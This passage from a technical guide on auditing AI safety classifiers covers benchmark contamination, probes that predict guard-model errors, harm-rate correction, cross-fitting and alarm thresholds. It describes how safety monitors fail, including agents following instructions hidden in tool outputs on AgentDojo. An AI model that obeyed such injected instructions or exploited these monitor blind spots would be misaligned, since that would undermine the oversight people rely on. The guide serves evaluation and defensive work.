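The probe's performance depended on the guard's internal activations. With them, it recovered 70% of Llama Guard 3's misses on SafeRLHF. A probe given only the guard's confidence score recovered 22%, because the guard had passed many of the missed items with high confidence. A probe given only word and character patterns from the text also did worse than the activation probe in all six cases.

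The same probes can monitor a deployed guard without new labels. Sandoval and Topcu simulated this with Llama Guard 3 by adding attacks from a harm category they had kept out of the probes' training data. As attacks rose from none to 30% of the traffic, the system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when attacks reached about 11.5%. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without attacks. After an alarm, refitting the probes on up to 1,200 newly labelled items brought performance back to within 5 points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases. Llama Guard 3 had not trained on this data, so known contamination doesn't affect these results.

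The weakest recovery, 0.29, came from WildGuard on WildGuardMix. About 10,000 of the 11,708 items in that test come from WildGuardTrain, so WildGuard had been trained on roughly 85% of them. The 45/35/20 split can't correct for this, because all three parts contain items from its training data. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that this probably left WildGuard with fewer misses to recover, but didn't measure the effect.

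Recovery can be high even on familiar data. Beaver's training data came from the same corpus as SafeRLHF, and its recovery there was the highest of all. However, that test used only held-out items, and Beaver started with far more disagreements with the policy.

### How an error predictor can learn the wrong errors

The published figures suggest what the probes learned in the WildGuard case. WildGuard disagreed with the judge on 6.8% of items but with WildGuardMix's own labels on only 1.3%. On at least four fifths of its supposed errors, therefore, WildGuard gave the dataset's label and the judge gave the other one. For Llama Guard 3 on the same dataset, the minimum is about a third, and for Beaver about a twentieth.

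So the probes mostly learned where the judge disagrees with the labels WildGuard was trained on. After correction, WildGuard's agreement with the dataset's labels fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. That may satisfy a deployer who trusts the judge's interpretation of the policy, but an auditor learns little about which harmful outputs WildGuard will miss in future, because WildGuard makes hardly any ordinary mistakes on items it was trained on.

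The problem can be worse if the guard has seen some topics and not others. Suppose the 400 seen items in the earlier benchmark are about weapons and the 600 unseen ones are about fraud. The guard misses 8 weapons items and 180 fraud items. If it also passes all of 400 safe responses about weapons, then 8 of the 408 weapons responses it passes are harmful, or 2%. On new weapons responses, it would miss 120 of 400 harmful ones instead of 8, so 120 of the 520 it passes would be harmful, or 23%. An auditor who followed the predictor would recheck the fraud responses and skip the weapons ones.

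The damage is smaller if the seen items are spread evenly across topics. The predictor would then underestimate the number of errors but might still rank verdicts well. If the guard's activations differ between seen and unseen items, a probe could even avoid the problem by learning that unseen items are riskier. It would then treat new outputs as riskier, because the guard has seen none of them.

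WildGuardMix would allow a direct test. An auditor could fit one predictor to WildGuard's errors on WildGuardTrain items and another to its errors on an equal number of WildGuardTest items, then test both on the remaining WildGuardTest items. If the first predictor did clearly worse, contamination would be the likely reason.

### What an auditor can do

The remedies below are in rough order of how much they require.

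| Remedy | What it needs | What can remain undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Training manifest | A list of the datasets the developer used | Unlisted data, unknown relatives and whatever the underlying language model read |
| Overlap removal | The training text | Paraphrases, translations and shared labelling rules |
| Items written after release | Writers and labellers | Old prompts in new wording; differences in difficulty |
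| Private test set | The same, plus secrecy | An advantage for guards whose developers wrote the test |
| Retraining without the items | The training data, the recipe and computing power | Whatever the underlying language model read |

A *training manifest* has to name the part of each dataset that was used, since "WildGuardMix" could mean the training set or the test set. Someone also has to read the manifest, because Baszta's training pool listed PL-Guard's test sets under their own names and the overlap still went unnoticed until Górski and colleagues ran their audit. If the manifest reveals a conflict, the simplest solution is to choose another guard or another benchmark. Even a complete manifest usually covers only the fine-tuning. Most guards start from a general language model that was trained on much of the public internet, possibly including the benchmark.

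The auditor should run the near-copy search described earlier on prompts alone as well as on whole prompt-response pairs, because a known prompt with a new response may not match as a pair. The auditor should then drop the matches from both the test data and the second stage's training table. If they stay in the training table, the second stage will still give the guard too much weight. Before dropping them, the auditor can compare the guard's recall on matched and unmatched items. Recall of 98% on matched items against 70% on unmatched ones, for example, suggests memorisation, though the matched items might also be easier.

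Items written after the guard's release can't be in its training data. For most audits, the best source is the chatbot's own recent responses to recent prompts. If the developer hosts the guard and updates it, the relevant date is the latest update. Writing new benchmark items takes more care, because a language model asked to write harmful prompts may reproduce well-known ones, and people who know the old benchmarks may imitate them. Once new items are published, the next version of the guard can train on them.

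A private test set stays out of guards' training data longer, but outsiders can't check its labels or difficulty. *AprielGuard* reports results on an internal benchmark of 4,326 agent workflows, where its own guard had an F1 of 0.86 for safety risks and the best competitor had 0.73. Because the benchmark was private, it's unlikely that any competitor had trained on it. But the guard's developers wrote the benchmark themselves, and they had also trained the guard on agent workflows. A private test should come from someone independent of all the guards' developers. Testing a guard that its developer hosts also gives that developer a copy of the test items.

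Retraining the guard is the most direct remedy, but it is often impossible because few developers release everything it requires. When they do, the computation may be manageable. Choi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter guard in about three hours on four GPUs. At that rate, training five fold models and a final refit would take about 18 hours, and the auditor could use ordinary out-of-fold scores again. The results would apply to the retrained guard, so they are most useful to an auditor who plans to deploy that version.

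When Choi and colleagues retrained a guard model without the human-written data, which came from HH-RLHF and Aegis 2.0, its average F1 fell from 78.5 to 73.9 on the public response benchmarks but only from 92.7 to 92.3 on their own new test set. The removed data may have helped because they were related to the public benchmarks, or because general examples help on general tests. As a control, an auditor could run the retraining again, this time removing an equal number of general examples unrelated to the benchmarks instead. If the public scores fell just as far, contamination would be an unlikely explanation.

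## What leakage does to an audit's findings

Besides an accuracy figure, people who commission an audit usually want to know how often the chatbot produces harmful output, which guard model is best, whether a second stage improves on the first, and what threshold keeps false alarms manageable. Leakage affects each of these findings differently and can make a system look worse as well as better.

### How often the chatbot produces harm

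Suppose the chatbot writes 100,000 responses in a month and the stack flags 5% of them. The harm rate isn't 5%, because the stack misses some harmful responses and flags some safe ones. To correct for this, the auditor needs the stack's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of safe responses that it passes. If h is the true share of harmful responses, then

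flagged rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose the specificity is 0.98. Because of leakage, the auditor measures a sensitivity of 0.95 and reports a harm rate of 0.03/0.93, or 3.2%. The true sensitivity is 0.70, which gives 0.03/0.68, or 4.4%. The auditor therefore undercounts harmful responses by about 1,200 a month.

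A confidence interval doesn't reveal the mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues start from this approximate variance:

variance of h = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + h²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n responses, s the sensitivity, c the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labelled harmful and safe responses. With 200 harmful and 800 safe responses, the leaked sensitivity gives a 95% interval of 2.2% to 4.3%, which excludes the true rate. The correct sensitivity gives an interval of 3.0% to 5.9%. About 90% of that variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so labelling more safe responses would narrow the interval most.

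Leakage that inflates the measured specificity instead raises the reported harm rate. If the sensitivity is 0.70 and the auditor measures a specificity of 0.98 when the true value is 0.96, the auditor reports a harm rate of 4.4% when the true rate is 0.01/0.66, or 1.5%. When harm is rare, this error matters much more than an error in sensitivity. Near the values in the example, overstating the specificity by one point raises the estimate by about 1.4 points, whereas overstating the sensitivity by one point lowers it by less than 0.1. A probe that has memorised the test items inflates both. If the auditor measures a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 when the true values are 0.70 and 0.96, the audit overstates the stack's accuracy and reports a harm rate of 3.2% for the chatbot, more than twice the true rate.

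The formula gives a negative estimate if the flagged rate is below the measured false alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. That study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, and the model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Any flagged rate below 3.2% therefore produced an estimate of zero. With only 94 pairs, the true false alarm rate could be from about 1% to 9%, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that there are no similar pairs.

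### Estimating harm from residuals

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can use a classifier's probabilities instead of its verdicts. The auditor labels a random sample of the chatbot's responses and calculates

estimate = average score on the unlabelled responses + average of (label − score) on the labelled ones

A *residual* is the difference between a label and its score. The average residual corrects the estimate for scores that are too low or too high overall.

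In-sample scores remove this correction. Suppose 4.4% of the responses are harmful, but a probe's scores on the unlabelled responses average only 2.5%. The auditor labels 1,000 responses and finds 44 harmful ones. If the probe has memorised those labels, its scores for the sample also average 4.4%, so the average residual (label minus score) is zero and the estimate stays at 2.5%. Out-of-fold scores for the same sample would average about 2.5%, like the scores on the unlabelled responses. The average residual would then be about 1.9 points, which would bring the estimate to about 4.4%.

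This can happen even if the probe memorises nothing. In a logistic regression with an unpenalised constant, the in-sample residuals average exactly zero, so the correction can't change the estimate.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the method with out-of-fold scores. For n labelled responses, N unlabelled ones and K folds, their estimate is

(1/KN) Σₖ Σᵤ f^(−k)(xᵤ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f^(−k(i))(xᵢ))

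where u runs over the unlabelled responses and i over the labelled ones. All K fold models score every unlabelled response, but only one of them scores each labelled response. A fold model's expected score is the same for a held-out response as for a new one, so its errors cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased. Scoring the unlabelled responses with the fold models also avoids the mismatch that arises when an auditor refits the probe.

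The general technique is *cross-fitting*. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) describes how to use it when measuring the effect of a treatment after machine learning has accounted for other variables. In the simplest version, the researcher fits the machine-learning model on half the data, uses the other half to estimate the effect, repeats both steps with the halves swapped, and averages the two estimates.

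Chernozhukov and colleagues also show that more data may not fix the bias from in-sample predictions. In their example, each prediction contains a small share of the item's own noise, equal to 1/N^(1/2 − ε) for N items. If ε is 0.1, the share falls from 6% with 1,000 items to 1% with 100,000. The bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error, so it grows by 58% relative to the standard error. In their simulation, two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias without noticeably widening the spread of the estimates.

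*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) pairs cross-fitting with formulas that are insensitive to small prediction errors. Here, adding the average residual provides that insensitivity. An auditor who averaged out-of-fold scores without adding the average residual would still report 2.5%.

In-sample residuals also make the confidence interval too narrow, because the standard error depends on how much the residuals vary, and in-sample residuals vary too little. Lee and Kim (2026), in *MEC*, call the problem "label reuse". They simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 1,000 unlabelled items and between 100 and 500 labelled ones. Nominal 95% intervals from in-sample residuals often had coverage below 95%, especially when labels were scarce. Out-of-fold residuals generally fixed this, but with 100 labels, two of the four kinds of model gave wider intervals than the labels alone.

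Fine-tuning can cause the same problem in a previously sound system. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) first fit a model to automated ratings, then freeze most of it and fit the rest to a small set of human labels. Optionally, they also fine-tune the whole model on those labels. They report that this full fine-tuning rarely makes predictions worse but invalidates their standard confidence intervals.

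The best method depends on how the auditor collected the labels. The table gives standard errors for a frozen guard with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, when 4.4% of responses are harmful and the auditor has labelled a random sample of 1,000 responses. The standard errors follow from formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and assume that there are enough unlabelled responses for these to add no uncertainty.

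| Method | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Counting the harmful responses in the sample | 0.65 points |
| Correcting with sensitivity and specificity | 0.78 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.57 points |
| The same, with the best weight on the guard's verdicts | 0.50 points |

With a random sample, the sensitivity-and-specificity correction does worse than simply counting. Its advantage is that it still works when the share of harmful responses in the labelled set differs from the share in the chatbot's traffic. Prediction-powered inference would be biased if the auditor had deliberately collected a labelled set that was 20% harmful. The auditor can also reuse the measured error rates every month, but only while the guard's error rates on harmful and safe responses stay the same.

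### Which guard model or chatbot is best

Leakage can reverse a ranking if it affects one system more than another. Suppose guard A catches 78% of new unsafe items and guard B catches 74%. Both catch 98% of the items they were trained on.

| Share of the benchmark's unsafe items used in training | A's reported recall | B's reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| None for either guard | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| None for A, 40% for B | 78.0% | 83.6% |
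| 40% for both | 86.0% | 83.6% |

If only B has seen part of the benchmark, it overtakes A once that share exceeds

(A's recall − B's recall) / (recall on seen items − B's recall) = 0.04/0.24

or about 17%. Equal contamination leaves the order intact but shrinks the gap from 4 points to 2.4. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the guards are about equally good.

New private data is a better basis for ranking detectors, though it can also favour one side. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested detectors on 929 unpublished prompts. The 770 harmless ones came from Singapore's public-service chatbots, and an automated process generated the 159 attacks. Le and colleagues warn that public datasets inflate accuracy by repeating well-known attack templates. On the private prompts, the guard Qwen3Guard-0.6B had an F1 of 0.54,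 gpt-oss-safeguard had 0.80, and GPT-5.1 with detailed judging instructions had 0.87. But Le and colleagues both wrote those instructions and assembled the test. The instructions and the test both treat forceful workflow commands as harmless, which probably helped their judges.

Comparing two chatbots raises a different problem, because a judge may make different errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but correcting both results with one shared set of judge error rates put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The first judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

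Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confidently wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels ranked the models correctly, although it put Gemma about 14 points ahead.

Leakage can create a mismatch similar to the one in Fiedler's example, which doesn't itself involve leakage. Suppose a stack flags 5% of the responses from each of two chatbots, and its true sensitivity and specificity are 0.70 and 0.98 for both. Both chatbots therefore have a harm rate of 4.4%. If a base model was trained on the labelled responses from only the first chatbot, the auditor might measure a sensitivity of 0.95 for that chatbot and 0.70 for the other. The first would then appear safer, with an estimated harm rate of 3.2% against 4.4%.

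Using the leaked error rates for both chatbots would give 3.2% for each. Both figures are too low, but the comparison is right. If the true error rates are the same for both chatbots, using the same wrong rates for each can't reverse their order as long as the denominator stays positive. In this example, using the leaked rates would shrink any difference between the chatbots by about 27%.

### Whether a second stage adds anything

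An auditor can measure what a second stage adds by comparing the stack with the best base model on the same test items. Leakage can hide a real gain if that base model was trained on some of those items.

The guard from the previous section catches 98% of the items it has seen and 70% of new ones, and it has seen 40% of the benchmark. If a second stage catches half of the guard's misses without adding false alarms, sensitivity on new outputs rises from 70% to 85%, a gain of 15 points. On the benchmark, it rises from 81.2% to 90.6%, a gain of only 9.4 points. If the guard had seen every benchmark item, the gain would be one point, and the auditor might discard a useful second stage.

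Leakage through a base model that the auditor trained can instead produce a false gain. In the earlier example of a model that memorises its training data, the stack beats the better base model by 20 points on a fully leaky test but scores 20 points below it on new outputs. Because that stack was badly trained, its loss on a fair test wouldn't justify concluding that combining the base models can't help.

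Gains from combining models are often small when the comparison is fair. Le and colleagues combined five language-model judges, choosing the weights and threshold on four folds and testing them on the fifth. They chose the thresholds for single judges the same way. The judges were frozen, so only the weights and thresholds needed held-out data.

| Number of judges | Combinations tested | Better than the best smaller combination within them | Best F1 |
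|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | – | 0.880 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| Three | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| Four | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

Even the best gain over a single judge, 0.021, is probably somewhat too high, because Le and colleagues picked the best of 25 combinations using the same results they report, and the test has only 159 attacks.

A gain measured on leaked data can persist after the leaked examples are removed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations help predict its refusals by comparing a monitor that used only text with one that also used activations. Of the 969 requests in the published test set, 207 were also in the training set. At thresholds intended to limit false alarms to 5%, adding activations raised the share of refusals detected by 10.6 points on the full test set. On the 762 requests absent from training, the gain was 8.3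 points, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 11.7. The overlap may have exaggerated the gain, but it did not account for all of it. Both monitors had trained on the repeated requests, so neither had an exclusive advantage.

### What threshold keeps false alarms within budget

To keep false alarms at 5%, an auditor might set the threshold at the score that only 5% of labelled safe responses exceed. If a base model trained on those responses, it scores them too low, and the threshold is then too low for new ones. Suppose the scores of new safe responses follow a normal distribution, and training lowers the scores of the labelled ones by one standard deviation. The threshold then flags 26% of new safe responses instead of 5%.

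The error goes the other way if the auditor sets the threshold to catch 95% of labelled harmful responses. If training has raised their scores by one standard deviation, the threshold is too high, and the stack catches only 74% of new harmful responses.

Preventing leakage doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an AI agent's tools. The monitors predicted whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Gao combined a text score and an activation probe using out-of-fold scores, with related cases in the same fold. Gao set the thresholds on 100 separate cases and ran the final test only once.

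The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt triggered the monitor, and as a detection if at least one unsafe attempt did. In the test, 75 cases had safe attempts, 38 had unsafe ones, and 31 had both.

| Monitor | AUC | False alarms, 5% setting | Unsafe cases caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Unsafe cases caught, 10% setting |
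|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 2 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0% | 2 of 38 | 18.7% | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last-token activations | 0.799 | 0% | 1 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 |

The probe on average activations, a secondary analysis, caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting despite its AUC of 0.922. That AUC compares individual attempts rather than whole cases. It gives equal weight to every pair of a safe and an unsafe attempt, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores. Those cases can raise the threshold above the score of every unsafe attempt without lowering the AUC much.

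The threshold must be stricter still when a case includes repeated attempts. If each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An auditor with an alarm budget of 5% of cases therefore can't use a threshold that flags 5% of attempts.

At the 10% setting, the first three monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of cases. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Gao calculated a 0.17% probability of so many false alarms from the last-token probe if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. The two sets contained different user tasks, so the scores of safe attempts probably differed between them. This is a change of distribution, not leakage, and out-of-fold scores can't correct it.

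The number of safe cases also limits which thresholds an auditor can justify. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent safe cases. The probability that the threshold's true false alarm rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^m. To bring that probability below 5%, m must be at least log(0.05)/log(0.95), which rounds up to 59. If the limit on the false alarm rate is 10% instead, the auditor needs 29 safe cases.

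With 59 cases, an auditor can certify a threshold, but it isn't useful because a score must exceed all 59 to raise an alarm. With more cases, the auditor can choose a lower threshold at the same level of confidence. Gao's 5% threshold was the second-highest score among 100 safe cases on AgentDojo and the 12th-highest among 372 in the refusal data. On ST-WebAgentBench, a test of agents that use websites, Gao had only 23 safe cases to set the threshold. The monitors therefore raised no alarms, even though one had an AUC of 0.874.

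These numbers are for independent cases, so 200 chatbot responses set aside from 40 prompts may be enough to certify a 10% limit but not a 5% one. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed harm, and it no longer holds if the traffic changes.

### What an audit report should disclose

Readers can't judge most of these problems from an AUC. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates, how the auditor measured them, and confidence intervals, along with the sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. Gao also recommends reporting exactly what the monitor predicts, when it reads its inputs, what counts as one case, and the burden an alarm imposes. A report on a stack should contain at least the following.

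| Fact to disclose | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The source and dates of the labelled responses, and how the auditor sampled them | Which outputs the results apply to |
| The number of harmful and safe responses, and of separate prompts or cases | How precise the results can be |
| Each base model's known training data, and the results of any search for overlap | Whether its scores may repeat the labels |
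| How the auditor produced the second stage's training scores and grouped the folds | Whether the second stage learned from leaked scores |
| Every choice that used labels, the data behind it, and the number of options tried | Whether selection inflated the results |
| The numbers of harmful responses caught and safe responses flagged at the final threshold | The error rates and their uncertainty |
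| The raw flagged rate and the correction applied to it | Whether the harm rate follows from the evidence |
| Results for each base model alone, on the same items | Whether the second stage adds anything |
| Separate error rates for each chatbot in a comparison | Whether the ranking could come from the judge's errors |
| The data behind the threshold, and the false alarm rate on later data | Whether the threshold holds in use |

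Raw counts are especially useful because readers can repeat the calculation. Suppose the auditor reports 5,000 flags among 100,000 responses, and a test in which the stack caught 140 of 200 harmful responses and flagged 16 of 800 safe ones. Those counts give a sensitivity of 0.70, a specificity of 0.98 and a harm rate of 4.4%. If the report also discloses that a base model trained on 80 of the harmful test responses, a reader can ask how many of the other 120 the stack caught and recalculate the harm rate.
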